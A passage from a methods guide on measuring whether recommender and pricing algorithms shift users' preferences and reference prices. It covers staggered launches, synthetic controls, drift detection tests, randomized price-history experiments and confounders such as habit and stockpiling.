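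Each recommender should stay the same throughout the experiment. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2025) reports simulations showing that retraining a model can change the direction in which it pushes the data. If the company retrains the new recommender every month, the carry-over from March may differ from the carry-over from June.

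### Staggered launches and difference-in-differences

Many companies have no holdout and launch a system country by country, so they can compare countries that have it with those that don't until the launch is complete. Suppose the video service launches the system in Spain in January but not yet in Portugal. Over the next six months, satisfaction rises from 60 to 66 in Spain and from 55 to 59 in Portugal. The difference-in-differences estimate of the launch's effect is 6 − 4 = 2 points.

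This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the launch, satisfaction in Spain would have risen by the same four points as in Portugal, even if the two countries started at different levels. Microsoft's researchers applied the method to randomly assigned users, whose trends should match apart from chance. The company didn't choose Spain at random, and may have launched there first because business was already improving.

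Negative controls, usually called placebo tests, work here too. Investigators can pretend that the launch happened six months early and repeat the calculation with data from before January. If satisfaction rose from 59 to 60 in Spain over those months and stayed at 55 in Portugal, the imaginary launch has an "effect" of one point. Spain was already pulling ahead, so the real launch probably accounts for only about one of the two points. Even a placebo effect of zero can't rule out an event that began in January, such as an advertising campaign timed to coincide with the launch. Randomizing the order in which countries get the system removes most of this problem, provided there are enough countries.

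Gradual changes in users can also mislead investigators. Suppose Portugal gets the recommender in July, six months after Spain, and in both countries it raises satisfaction by one point after six months and by a total of three after a year. Nothing else changes. Between July and December, Portugal gains one point, while Spain goes from one point to three, a gain of two. If investigators use Spain as the comparison for Portugal, they estimate an effect of 1 − 2 = −1 point, although the recommender raised satisfaction in both countries.

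They should therefore compare each country only with countries that don't have the system yet. Once every country has it, there is nothing left to compare with, even though a change in taste that takes a year may still be incomplete. If the company wants to measure slow changes, it has to keep the system out of some countries for a year or more.

### Synthetic controls

When no single country has followed the same trend as Spain, Spain can be compared with a synthetic control, which is an average of several countries weighted to match Spain as closely as possible before the launch. For example, an average of 50% Portugal, 30% Italy and 20% Greece may have followed Spanish satisfaction closely for two years. Six months after the launch, satisfaction is 62 in Portugal, 66 in Italy and 65 in Greece, so the synthetic control is at 0.5 × 62 + 0.3 × 66 + 0.2 × 65 = 63.8. Spain is at 66, so the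 estimated effect is 2.2 points.

This works only if the mixture would have kept matching Spain without the launch. A long and close match beforehand makes that more plausible, because a mixture that responded differently to seasons and hit series would have diverged from Spain. But if investigators have many countries and only a few months of data, they can find weights that match Spain by luck. The launch also mustn't affect the comparison countries. If a rival responds by buying crime dramas for all of Europe, its purchases affect both Spain and the mixture, so the estimate won't include that effect.

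For the placebo test, investigators pretend that each comparison country had the launch and build a synthetic version of it from the others. Suppose there are 19 such countries, and their gaps after the imaginary launch range from −1.5 to +1.4 points. Spain's gap of 2.2 points is then the largest of the 20. If the launch had no effect and every country was equally likely to have the largest gap, Spain would have it 5% of the time. With only three comparison countries, Spain would have it 25% of the time. Countries whose synthetic versions matched them poorly before the launch need separate treatment, since large gaps are normal for them.

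Difference-in-differences and synthetic controls both need measurements from before the launch. If the company has recorded only clicks, it can estimate only the effect on clicks. To study preferences this way, it has to start showing the test menu in every country long before the first launch.

### CheckerBoard drift detection

An automatic detector could save much of this work if it could recognise changes caused by a model. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) classifies drift by its causal origin and shows in simulations that different origins leave different patterns in the data, so the pattern can help narrow down the cause. For instance, people's choices can change while the mix of people stays the same. But a recommender and a hit series on a rival channel can both produce that pattern, so investigators still have to intervene to tell them apart.

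Gower-Winter and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between performative and intrinsic drift, propose such an intervention for models that sort cases into two classes. Their method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern:

1. Choose one feature of the incoming cases, such as how much crime a viewer watched last month, and divide its range into regions.
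2. For a fixed number of cases, called a trial, predict "crime fan" for everyone in one region and "not a crime fan" for everyone in the next, whatever the evidence. Swap these predictions in the next trial, and keep alternating.
3. In each trial, compare the first cases with the last. For each class, record how its density (how common it is) changed where the forced prediction was right and where it was wrong.
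4. After the last trial, compare the two lists of changes with a Mann-Whitney test. This test ranks all the changes together and calculates whether one list ranks higher than chance would explain.

If correct predictions make similar cases more common, as in a self-fulfilling feedback loop, the first list should contain larger increases. An outside trend toward crime dramas doesn't depend on the forced predictions, so it should affect both lists equally.

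Gower-Winter and colleagues generated artificial data from clusters of similar cases, with random starting weights between 0 and 1. Whenever a prediction matched a chosen target, the cluster's weight changed by a fixed amount, and the size of that amount set the strength of the performative drift. In most tests, a run had 100,000 cases split into trials of 1,000, and the method compared the first and last 100 cases of each trial. The researchers used a significance level of 0.01 and repeated each setting 50 times.

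Longer trials made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to build up. When only one of the two classes responded to predictions, the method detected the drift in 72% of runs at a drift strength of 0.001 and in 94% at 0.01. At 0.0001, it raised an alarm in 10% of runs, no more often than with no performative drift. Nobody knows which of these strengths, if any, is close to that of the drift a real recommender causes.

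The method also worked well despite most outside changes. Sudden changes caused serious problems only when they happened more often than the trials alternated. Gradual changes did little harm on average, but if a group of cases drifts from one region into another during a trial, the method can raise a false alarm or miss a real effect.

Gower-Winter and colleagues then added artificial performative drift to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for water quality and loan applications, except when the drift was weakest. It failed completely for credit card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. It may also fail for online shops, where purchases are often rare.

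Across the experiments, the method raised false alarms in 0 to 20% of runs without performative drift. This is high for a significance level of 0.01, although Gower-Winter and colleagues consider it low. At that level, with one test for each of the two classes, about one run in 50 should raise a false alarm, but in two of the experiments about five in 50 did. Suppose a company checks 100 systems, ten of which influence their data. If the method detects nine of those and raises false alarms for 10% of the other 90, half of its 18 alarms will be false.

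The forced predictions would also make a video service treat comedy fans as crime fans for thousands of recommendations, and make a bank refuse loans to people it expects to repay them. Letting the normal model handle part of the traffic means fewer bad decisions but weakens the test. In one setting, detection fell from 100% to 58% when a simple model handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it handled half. That model also affected the data, which soon stabilized and stopped drifting. The data from a recommender that has run for years may have stabilized in the same way, so the method could miss a change in users that happened long ago.

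Even a correct alarm from CheckerBoard would not show that anyone's preferences had changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes two forms of performative drift. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same, while in concept shift that relationship changes. CheckerBoard tests for changes in how common certain cases are. If treating people as crime fans brings more crime fans to the service, it can raise an alarm even though no individual viewer's preferences have changed.

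### A simpler test with random predictions

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes a newer method that gives each case one of two predictions by coin flip instead of following a checkerboard pattern. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two groups' outcome rates differ by more than chance would explain. A company can run this test while collecting data, before it trains or deploys a model.

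They also estimate how many cases each group needs. If the outcome occurs at rate a under one prediction and b under the other, the number at a significance level of 0.05 is:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

For rates of 10% and 13%, this gives about 870 per group. That is a bare minimum, because the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. The earlier rule of thumb, which aims for an 80% chance of detection, gives 1,600.

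Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and the click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was so small, and clicks so rare, that the method detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. In the women's data, the method detected an effect in at most 4.2% of samples, which is consistent with its 5% significance level.

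The comparison pools all cases, so opposite effects can cancel out. If a prediction makes crime fans click more and comedy fans click less, the overall click rate may not change. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore warn that a negative result doesn't rule out an influence. A positive result shows only that a prediction affected the outcome of the same case, not that past predictions changed anyone's preferences. For example, an item in the centre of the page may get more clicks simply because people notice it.

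## Testing whether a pricing algorithm moves reference prices

Prices are easier to hold constant than recommendations. A grocery app can charge every customer €9 for a bag of dark roast on the same day, whatever they paid before. If customers with different price histories then buy different amounts, their past prices may have affected them. A likely reason is that people compare the current price with a reference price, the price they treat as normal.

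### A demand model with a reference price

Agrawal and Tang (2024), in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects*, use a common model of this comparison:

D(p, r) = b − ap + g·max(r − p, 0) − l·max(p − r, 0)

D is the expected number of sales at price p when customers have reference price r. Without reference effects, sales would be b at a price of zero and would fall by a for every extra euro. The third term adds sales when the price is below the reference price, which customers experience as a gain. The last term subtracts sales when the price is above it, which they experience as a loss. The weights g and l set the size of these effects, and customers are loss averse if l is larger than g.

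Suppose b = 100, a = 5, g = 2 and l = 4, and the app charges €9. Customers with a reference price of €9 buy 55 bags a week. Those with a reference price of €8 buy 51, and those with a reference price of €10 buy 57.

Reference prices change as customers see new prices. Agrawal and Tang compare two rules for this:

exponential smoothing: r_{t+1} = ζr_t + (1 − ζ)p_t

average of all past prices: r_{t+1} = (r_1 + p_1 + … + p_t) ÷ (t + 1)

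Under exponential smoothing, customers forget old prices faster when ζ (between 0 and 1) is smaller. Under averaging, every past price counts equally, so each new price matters less the longer the product has been on sale. Suppose the app has charged €9 for a year and then charges €10 for eight weeks. The reference price rises to €9.83 under exponential smoothing with ζ = 0.8 per week, but only to €9.13 under averaging.

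The rule also determines how much a seller can gain by influencing reference prices. Agrawal and Tang prove that, under averaging, a seller can earn close to the maximum revenue by starting with a high price and never raising it, because the early prices make the later ones look like bargains. Keeping one price throughout can earn much less. Under exponential smoothing, earlier research found that a constant price earns nearly as much as any other plan if customers are loss averse and base demand is linear in price. An algorithm that accounts for reference prices therefore has a stronger incentive to raise them when customers have long memories. Labels such as "28% less than usual" and websites that track prices can help customers remember past prices for longer.

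### Algorithms that ignore price history

Many pricing algorithms estimate demand from the current price alone. Such an algorithm can still move reference prices, and its demand estimates will then be wrong because they don't account for the change.

Suppose the app has charged €8 for a long time and sells 60 bags a week. The algorithm tries €9, and sales drop to 51. It estimates that each extra euro reduces weekly sales by nine, although a permanent increase would reduce them by only five. The other four sales are lost only while customers still think of €8 as normal. The line through the two observations, D = 132 − 9p, puts the revenue-maximizing price at €7.33. If the app adopts that price permanently, its weekly revenue eventually falls from €480 to €464. A permanent price of €10 would have raised it to €500.

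If the algorithm keeps charging €9 instead, customers get used to the price and sales gradually recover from 51 to 55. With ζ = 0.8, about two-thirds of this recovery happens within five weeks. The recovery is a delayed effect of the algorithm's own price increase, a case of performative drift. But because the price stays constant during the recovery, a model that includes only the current price can fit the recovery only as growth in demand.

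Kazerouni and Van Roy (2017) point out in *Learning to Price with Reference Effects* that models in which demand depends only on the current price cannot learn reference effects, however much data they get. Their own model lets demand depend on the last n prices as well. They add that trying out individual prices may not be enough. If an algorithm picks a random price between €8 and €10 each week, the reference price stays near €9, and the algorithm rarely collects data on how demand responds when a long stretch at €10 ends in a cut. Their method therefore sets the prices for a whole sales season in advance, such as the weekly prices of a winter coat, and updates its estimates when the season ends.

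This requires more data. In the linear version of Kazerouni and Van Roy's model, a memory of n periods requires 2 + n(n + 1)/2 parameters, or 38 for a memory of eight weeks. The basic version also assumes that market conditions stay the same from season to season. If a cold winter increases demand for coats while the algorithm is trying a new sequence of prices, its estimate of the sequence's effect may include the extra sales. Their extended version includes data on market conditions, but that helps only with conditions the seller has recorded.

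### Randomising price histories

An experiment can deal with unrecorded conditions by giving different customers different price histories at the same time. It is a version of the earlier post-period design:

1. Randomly assign customers to two groups of equal size. Charge one group €8 and the other €10 for several months.
2. Then charge both groups €9, and show them the same description of the product with no mention of earlier prices.
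3. Compare total purchases, counting everyone from the original groups, including those who have stopped buying.

The table uses the numbers from the demand model and assumes that each group has fully adapted to its price.

| Weekly sales | €8 history | €10 history | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, each group at its own price | 60 | 50 | – |
| Both groups at €9 | 51 | 57 | 6 |
| Both groups at €9, with a demand surge of 10 | 61 | 67 | 6 |

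The surge raises sales equally in both groups, so the gap stays at 6. A before-and-after comparison would be misleading. In the first group, sales rise from 60 to 61 despite the higher price, so customers could appear not to mind paying more. In the second, sales rise from 50 to 67, which makes a one-euro price cut look far more effective than it is.

Adding a third group that has always paid €9 shows the effects of losses and gains separately. This group buys 55 bags at €9 without the surge, so the group with the €8 history buys 4 fewer because of the loss, and the group with the €10 history buys 2 more because of the gain. The gap between the first two groups also depends on the common price. In this model, it would be 8 bags at €11, where both face a loss, and 4 at €7, where both get a gain.

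A short experiment can miss the effect. Suppose all customers start with a year at €9 and the first stage lasts eight weeks. The gap at €9 would then be about 5 bags under exponential smoothing with ζ = 0.8, but only 0.8 bags under averaging. A small gap may therefore mean that customers have long memories, not that they ignore past prices. The weeks after the switch to a common price help tell these cases apart. Under exponential smoothing, 59% of the gap disappears within four weeks, while under averaging it hardly shrinks.

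Fixed prices of €8 and €10 show whether past prices matter. To find out whether a particular algorithm has moved reference prices, investigators need to compare customers whose price history comes from that algorithm with customers whose history comes from a comparison condition, such as the previous pricing rule. If the algorithm leaves customers with a reference price of €9.50 and the previous rule leaves them with €9, the two groups' purchases at a common price of €9 differ by only one bag. The company has to override the algorithm during the measurement, because the algorithm would otherwise respond to the difference that investigators are trying to measure. Investigators also shouldn't group customers by the prices they were charged, because a personalised algorithm may charge more to people who were always willing to pay more.

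### An experiment with vending machines

Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, ran an experiment of this kind with a company that sells fresh food from vending machines in the United States. Xu set the prices, not an algorithm. In the first stage, Xu randomly assigned 818 locations to three price levels for three to six months. Prices stayed the same at 367 locations, rose by 3% at 286 and rose by 6% at 165.

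Customers see the price only after they activate a machine's screen, so researchers can separate the decision to approach from the decision to buy. After a 3% price increase, fewer people activated the screens, but the number recovered over the following months. The share of those people who bought something recovered less. This is consistent with people gradually accepting the new price as normal.

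In the second stage, during March and April 2025, some machines from each group cut their prices to 93% of the original level between 3 and 5 p.m. on Mondays and Tuesdays. Customers at these machines faced the same price but had previously seen different ones. A 10% higher past price was associated with about 1% more revenue over the whole eight weeks and almost 3% more in the first four. The effect was not statistically significant in the last four. The largest difference in past prices was 6%, so the observed effects were smaller than these figures.

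Price-sensitive customers may have left during the first stage, but their departure alone can't explain the result. Their departure would have reduced total revenue at the machines with higher past prices, and Xu found an increase. It could, however, be enough to raise the share of approaching customers who buy, because reluctant buyers would no longer approach.

The screens are a more serious problem because they displayed the discounted price next to the crossed-out regular price, which was higher in the groups with higher past prices. Customers may have responded to the crossed-out price rather than to their memory of past prices. Xu argues that such a response should not have faded, because the display stayed the same. But people may stop noticing a familiar display. Each group also continued to see its own regular price outside the discount hours, which should have maintained the difference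 in reference prices. Leaving the crossed-out price off the screen would have given a cleaner test.

Xu also used the data to simulate a company that ignores reference prices. With fixed prices taken from an A/B test, the company made a profit of $15.02 per machine per day. When it chose new prices using an ordinary demand estimate from the same test, profit fell to $10.52, because the estimate included customers' reactions to gains and losses in their sensitivity to price itself. With correct estimates of price sensitivity, profit was $18.20, and planning for future reference prices raised it only to $19.19, so most of the harm came from the wrong estimate. Real profits could differ, because the simulated customers behave exactly as Xu's model assumes.

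### Experiments with past discounts

Two older papers report field experiments that varied discounts instead of regular prices. *Long-Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers* (Anderson and Simester, 2004) reports three studies, begun in early 1999, with a mail-order company that sold durable goods. The company sent randomly chosen households one of two versions of a catalogue. Both versions described the same items as on sale, but the discounts averaged about 30% in one and 60% in the other. Afterwards, everyone who had bought from either version received the same catalogues at the same prices.

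The table shows what these buyers went on to purchase.

| Customers | Followed for | Later items per buyer, deep vs shallow discount | Average price of later items, deep vs shallow discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 28 months | 6.89 vs 7.67 | $84.86 vs $95.51 |
| New, first study | 24 months | 1.82 vs 1.59 | $92.30 vs $95.94 |
| New, second study | 22 months | 1.33 vs 0.99 | $95.49 vs $106.36 |

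Established customers bought less after a deep discount, as a lower reference price would predict, but new customers bought more. Anderson and Simester repeated the first study of new customers because the difference it found was only marginally significant. They suggest that low prices gave new customers a good impression of a company they knew little about. Established customers who had bought rarely and not recently reacted like new ones, later buying an average of 3.18 items after a deep discount and 2.45 after a shallow one.

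These comparisons include only people who bought from the test catalogue, and the deep discounts attracted more buyers. Among established customers, 3.19% bought from the deep-discount version and 2.02% from the other. The extra buyers had ordered less often in the past. Once Anderson and Simester adjusted for purchase history, the difference in how many items people later bought disappeared. The difference in average price remained, at $10.75, and was concentrated among people who used to buy expensive items. A lower reference price could explain this, but so could a greater interest in bargains.

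In *Dynamic effects of price promotions*, Elberg, Gardete and colleagues (2018) avoided this selection problem by tracking supermarket customers whether or not they had bought a discounted item. The experiment covered 170 products in ten Chilean supermarkets. *The Lingering Impact of Promotional Price Cuts* (Hawk, 2017) reports that for five weeks, some stores offered 30% discounts while others offered 10% on the same products. All the stores then offered 10% for the next five weeks. The data included more than 200,000 customers.

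In the second half, customers of the stores that had offered deep discounts were 22.4% more likely to buy promoted items. This difference was 61% as large as the immediate effect of offering a deep discount instead of a shallow one. The same experiment in a smaller chain had effects in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. The treatment also varied between stores, and with ten stores the experiment provides much less information than the number of customers suggests.

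The reference-price model predicts the opposite result. Suppose coffee normally costs €10, and five weeks of discounts have given one group of customers a reference price of €7 and the other €9. If both groups then see a price of €9, the model predicts sales of 47 in the first group and 55 in the second. Elberg and colleagues propose that deep discounts teach customers to look for deals, so that they then notice even small discounts, including those on competing brands.

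### What a gap proves

If investigators assigned the price histories at random and everyone then faced the same price and display, a difference in purchases between the groups that is too large to be chance shows that past prices affect current purchases. The cause may still be something other than a reference price. In the Chilean supermarkets, past prices moved purchases in the opposite direction from a reference-price effect.

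A gap in the predicted direction can have other causes. People who used to pay €8 may put off buying because they expect that price to return, and people who used to pay €10 may have concluded that the coffee is better. Stockpiling, habit and a change in the mix of customers can also produce gaps.

Varying the experiment can test some of these explanations. To check whether people are waiting for a lower price, the app can promise randomly chosen customers in both groups that the price will stay at €9 for three months. If the gap shrinks from 6 bags to 2 among those who believe the promise, most of the gap probably came from waiting. To check beliefs about quality, the app can ask customers to rate the coffee's freshness and flavour, or both groups can taste it first.

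Even a confirmed change in reference prices wouldn't show that anyone's taste in coffee had changed. A test menu on which all coffees cost the same would show whether people also ranked them differently.

### Asking customers what price they expect

Investigators can also measure reference prices more directly by asking customers. Before showing the current price, the app can ask a random subset of them, "What do you expect a bag of dark roast to cost today?" and pay a small reward for accurate answers. The question draws attention to prices, so investigators should measure the purchase gap among customers who weren't asked.

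The answers help to interpret the purchases. Suppose customers with the €8 history expect to pay €8.20, customers with the €10 history expect €9.70, and the second group buys more at €9. If the gaps in expectations and purchases then fade at the same rate, a reference price becomes a more plausible explanation for the purchase gap. If expectations converge within two weeks but the purchase gap lasts for three months, something other than a reference price is probably sustaining it.

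The price a customer expects to pay may differ from the price that feels normal. A customer may expect to pay €10 because the app has charged that for weeks, yet still consider €8 the proper price. Researchers can add a second question about what the coffee normally costs and a third about what price would be fair. The bidding procedure described earlier can't replace these questions, because bids also depend on how much customers like the coffee.

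Researchers can also use surveys to study how long reference prices last, without changing prices in a shop. Sonti (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Demand and Reference Price Persistence*, registered a plan for another wave of an online experiment on this question that randomly assigns individual respondents from a representative US sample. Such experiments are cheaper than field experiments, but what people say they would buy may differ from what they actually buy.

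### Customers who compare prices

Price experiments can underestimate the effect on reference prices if customers learn what others pay. Suppose customers give their own past price a weight of 80% and the other group's 20%. The two reference prices are then €8.40 and €9.60 instead of €8 and €10, and the gap between the groups' purchases at €9 falls from 6 bags to 3.6. Price-tracking websites can have the same effect even if customers never talk to each other.

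Assigning prices by location reduces this contact. In the vending-machine experiment, almost 98% of customers saw only one of the three price levels at the machines. That figure doesn't include prices they heard about from colleagues, although such conversations are less likely when the locations are far apart.

Online shops can assign prices to individual customers, which gives far more independent comparisons. *The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms* describes an experiment at the online marketplace Alibaba with more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers. Randomly chosen customers received discounts on products in their shopping carts. But individual prices make it more likely that two people in the same household or office will discover they paid different amounts.

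A customer who learns that she paid €10 while her neighbour paid €8 may feel cheated and stop buying. If anger reduces the €10 group's purchases at €9 from 57 bags a week to 54, the gap between the groups falls from 6 to 3, and the investigators would underestimate the effect of reference prices. If customers in both groups are angry at the company for experimenting on them, sales can fall in both groups while the gap stays the same.

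To detect such reactions, investigators can track complaints and cancellations in each group. After the final purchase measurement, they can ask customers whether they knew that others had paid different prices and whether they considered their own price fair. Asking earlier could alert people to price differences they hadn't noticed. It is better to keep customers who knew in the main comparison, because excluding them could bias it. People who compare prices probably care more about them, and more of them may speak up in the group that paid more. Investigators can also plan in advance how much contact customers have with people who paid different prices, for example by giving some neighbourhoods a single price and mixing prices in others. If the gap is much smaller in the mixed neighbourhoods, customers comparing prices with each other are probably affecting the result.

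A company can reduce the unfairness by refunding the difference to everyone who paid more. It should wait until after the measurement, because a customer who gets €2 back per bag may start to think of €8 as the price she paid.

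## Telling reference prices from habit, stockpiling and customer mix in sales records

Price experiments take months and can anger customers, so investigators often start with a company's existing sales records. Suppose these records show that customers who paid low prices in the past buy less at today's price. A lower reference price would explain this, but the same pattern can appear when no customer has a reference price.

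### A loss effect without reference prices

Suppose the grocery app flips a coin each week to charge everyone either €8 or €10 for dark roast. It has 1,000 steady customers, who buy a bag 40% of the time at either price, and 1,000 bargain hunters, who buy 40% of the time at €8 but only 10% at €10. Nobody pays attention to past prices.

An investigator can't tell which customers are steady buyers and which are bargain hunters. She sorts them by the price they last paid and treats that as their reference price. Bargain hunters rarely buy at €10, so 80% of them last paid €8, compared with half of the steady customers.

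| Last price paid | Steady customers | Bargain hunters | Share who buy at €8 | Share who buy at €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €8 | 500 | 800 | 40% | 21.5% |
| €10 | 500 | 200 | 40% | 31.4% |

At €10, customers who last paid €8 buy less than the others, but at €8, customers who last paid €10 buy no more than the others. Price-sensitive customers collect in the group with the lower "reference price", and this alone produces the pattern. It looks like extreme loss aversion, as if customers responded to a price increase but not to an equal decrease. Bell and Lattin (2000), in *Looking for Loss Aversion in Scanner Panel Data*, identify such differences in price sensitivity as a confounder in supermarket purchase records.

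One test is to use the prices the app displayed instead of the prices each customer paid. Everyone saw the same prices, so last week's price can't sort customers by type. At €10, an average of 25% of customers buy, whatever the app charged the week before, and the false effect disappears. But each week then provides only one price history for the whole app, however many customers it has. The test fails if the app personalises its prices.

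### Why customer fixed effects are not enough

Analysts often deal with differences between customers by adding fixed effects, which compare each customer with her own average. In the example, steady customers buy 40% of the time on average and bargain hunters 25%. Subtracting these averages shrinks the gap at €10 from ten points to five, but creates a five-point gap at €8, where there was none. This happens because fixed effects remove differences in how much customers buy on average, but not in how they respond to price. The model also has to let price sensitivity vary between customers, and estimating it takes many purchases per customer at different prices.

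Comparing a customer with her own average over a short record can also make it look as if buying puts her off buying more, even when it has no effect. Suppose she buys coffee in two weeks out of four, and chance alone determines which two. A purchase in one week leaves only one purchase for the other three weeks, so she buys a third of the time in the week after a purchase and two-thirds of the time after a week without one. If she buys in 50 weeks out of 100, the figures are 49.5% and 50.5%, and the error almost vanishes. The last price a customer paid depends on when she last bought, so this error can also affect estimates of reference prices.

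### Habit

Economists call it state dependence when a purchase itself changes the chance of the next one. A discount on dark roast attracts extra buyers, some of whom keep buying it at full price out of habit. Low past prices then increase later sales, whereas a reference-price effect would reduce them. In the demand model from the price experiments, customers with an €8 history buy 4 fewer bags at €9 than customers who have always paid €9. If habit adds 4 bags, the two effects cancel out and the sales records show no effect of past prices.

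Differences in taste between customers can look like habit. Suppose half of the customers choose dark roast 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, regardless of what they bought last time. Customers who last bought dark roast will choose it again 68% of the time, while those who last bought light roast will choose dark 32% of the time. Keane (1997), in *Modeling Heterogeneity and State Dependence in Consumer Choice Behavior*, discusses the error of mistaking such taste differences for habit, known as spurious state dependence. He adds that the opposite error, in which a model ignores real habits and so exaggerates how much customers differ, gets less attention.

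Habit makes a customer more likely to repeat her last purchase, so it affects the order of her purchases in a way that stable tastes don't. Investigators can test for this by shuffling each customer's purchases many times and counting how often she buys the same coffee twice in a row. If the real order has more repeats than almost all of the shuffled ones, something other than stable tastes is producing them. That could be habit, but a long discount or a cold month can also produce runs of the same coffee. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that repeat buying of packaged goods remained after flexible controls for differences in preferences, and that lasting swings in taste did not explain it. The causes they consider include the effort of searching for alternatives, which would not be a preference shift, and a change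 in preferences from buying or using the product.

To separate habit from reference prices, investigators need something that changes purchases but not prices. For example, the app could show dark roast at the top of the screen to randomly chosen customers for a month, at the usual price. If these customers still buy more of it than other customers afterwards, a reference price can't be the reason, although they may have learned that the coffee is good.

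### Purchases before the records begin

Sales records usually start long after customers have begun to buy. A customer's first recorded purchase therefore already reflects both her tastes and her habits, and there are no earlier records to separate them. Controlling for differences between customers doesn't solve this initial-conditions problem, which the economist James Heckman analysed in 1981.

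Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, measured the resulting error with simulated margarine purchases by 2,000 households on 30 shopping trips each. In their model, habit multiplies the odds that a household buys its usual brand instead of nothing by e^γ. The average γ was 1, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. They tried two common shortcuts:

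- If the analysis assumes that households have no habit at the start, the average estimate of γ is 0.76. The model attributes some of the effect of habit to taste.
- If the analysis takes the habit at the start as given, as though it had nothing to do with taste, the average estimate is 3.04, or a factor of about 21. Households tend to start with a brand they like, and the model attributes their continuing preference for it to habit.

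About 45% of the simulated households never switched from their initial brand, so their records contain little that could separate the two causes.

Simonov and colleagues propose treating each household's starting habit as unknown and drawing it from the long-run pattern that the household's tastes would produce. This method gave an average estimate of 1.07. It assumes that buying patterns had settled before the records began, which is plausible for margarine. The assumption is much less plausible if the records start just after a company launches a pricing algorithm, because customers' habits still reflect the old prices. The company should use records that begin long before the launch.

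The shortcuts are still useful as a quick check for habit. When the simulation contained no habit, both gave estimates near zero. On real margarine purchases by 429 households in Denver, they gave 0.67 and 3.10, and the corrected estimate was 1.14. Since even the lower shortcut estimate is clearly above zero, habit probably matters in these purchases. The check can fail if buying a brand makes people less likely to choose it next time, for example because they like variety.

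Reference prices also have an initial-conditions problem. When customers have long memories, their reference prices can still depend mostly on prices from before the records began, even months into the data.

### Stockpiling

A customer who buys three bags of coffee at a discounted €8 each doesn't need more the following week. Sales fall after the discount, just as they would if customers had come to regard €8 as the normal price.

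Hendel and Nevo (2002), in *Sales and Consumer Inventory*, studied two years of purchases by about 1,000 households, along with sales at nine supermarkets in a large city in the American Midwest. When laundry detergent was on sale, stores sold 4.7 times as much as in weeks without a sale, but only 2.0 times as much if it had also been on sale the week before. Households buying on sale also bought larger quantities, bought sooner after their previous purchase and waited longer until the next one. If people had simply used more detergent because it was cheap, the timing of their purchases would not have changed like this.

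The same evidence can't rule out reference prices. A customer who has come to expect €8 will also buy early when she sees a bargain and wait when the price returns to €10. Hendel and Nevo found that sales at the regular price increased with the time since the last discount, which they explain by households using up their stockpiles. Reference prices that slowly recover after a discount would produce the same increase.

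Storage space provides a better test, because it limits how much people can stockpile but shouldn't affect what price they consider normal. In the study, households in the area with smaller homes bought less often on sale. Dog owners, who may have larger homes, bought on sale more often, while owning a cat made no difference. These patterns support the stockpiling explanation, though dog owners may also differ from other people in other ways.

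Investigators can also compare storable goods with perishable ones, which people can't stockpile. If sales of fresh bread fall after a discount as much as sales of coffee do, stockpiling is unlikely to be the main cause. But shops may rarely discount perishable goods. Hendel and Nevo, for example, found almost no temporary price cuts in milk data from another city.

Another test is to compare the extra sales during a discount with the drop in sales afterwards. Suppose a discount sells 100 extra bags of coffee, and sales over the next two months fall 160 bags short of normal. Stockpiling only makes people buy earlier, so it can explain at most 100 of the missing bags. A shortfall of less than 100 proves little, because people may drink more coffee when they have more at home.

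Stockpiling also makes demand look too sensitive to price. In Hendel and Nevo's rough calculation for detergent, discounts averaged 16.2% and purchases on sale were 32.4% larger than other purchases. That suggests a price elasticity of 2, meaning that a 1% price cut raises demand by 2%. Spreading each household's purchases over the time until it next bought detergent gave an elasticity of only 1.15, so the first figure was 74% too high. But the first figure also reflects differences between households, because those that often buy on sale tend to buy more each time. Within the same household, purchases on sale were only about 24% larger, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5, or just under 30% too high. Customer mix therefore seems to account for more than half of the apparent error from stockpiling. *Measuring the Implications of Sales and Consumer Inventory Behavior* (Hendel and Nevo,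 2006), a later study that used a full model of household behaviour, also found an overestimate of 30%.

### Prices that follow demand

In the examples so far, prices did not depend on demand. A pricing algorithm usually raises prices when demand is strong, and this can produce a false reference-price effect even if customers are all alike and never stockpile.

Suppose demand for coffee goes through busy and quiet spells, and each week has an 80% chance of being the same type as the week before. At €9, the app sells 60 bags in a busy week and 50 in a quiet one. The algorithm charges €10 in busy weeks and €8 in quiet ones, except in a few randomly chosen test weeks, when it charges every customer €9. An investigator looks only at the test weeks.

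If the previous price was €10, the previous week was busy, so this week is probably busy too and average sales are 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 bags. If the previous price was €8, average sales are 52 bags. The gap of 6 bags is as large as the one in the earlier experiment with randomised price histories, but here nobody has a reference price. Randomising the current price doesn't remove the gap, because the algorithm chose the past prices in response to demand.

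The timing of discounts can also hide a real reference-price effect. Hendel and Nevo cite research in which shops held sales more often in periods of high demand, which makes low past prices coincide with strong demand.

### A placebo test with future prices

Customers can't respond to a price that nobody has set yet, so investigators can check whether this week's sales are related to next week's price. In the example, average sales in test weeks are 58 bags when the next price is €10 and 52 when it is €8. This six-bag gap equals the gap for past prices, which is a strong sign that the algorithm is following demand.

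With more varied prices, investigators can use a regression:

sales_t = a + b·p_t + c·p_{t−1} + d·p_{t+1} + error

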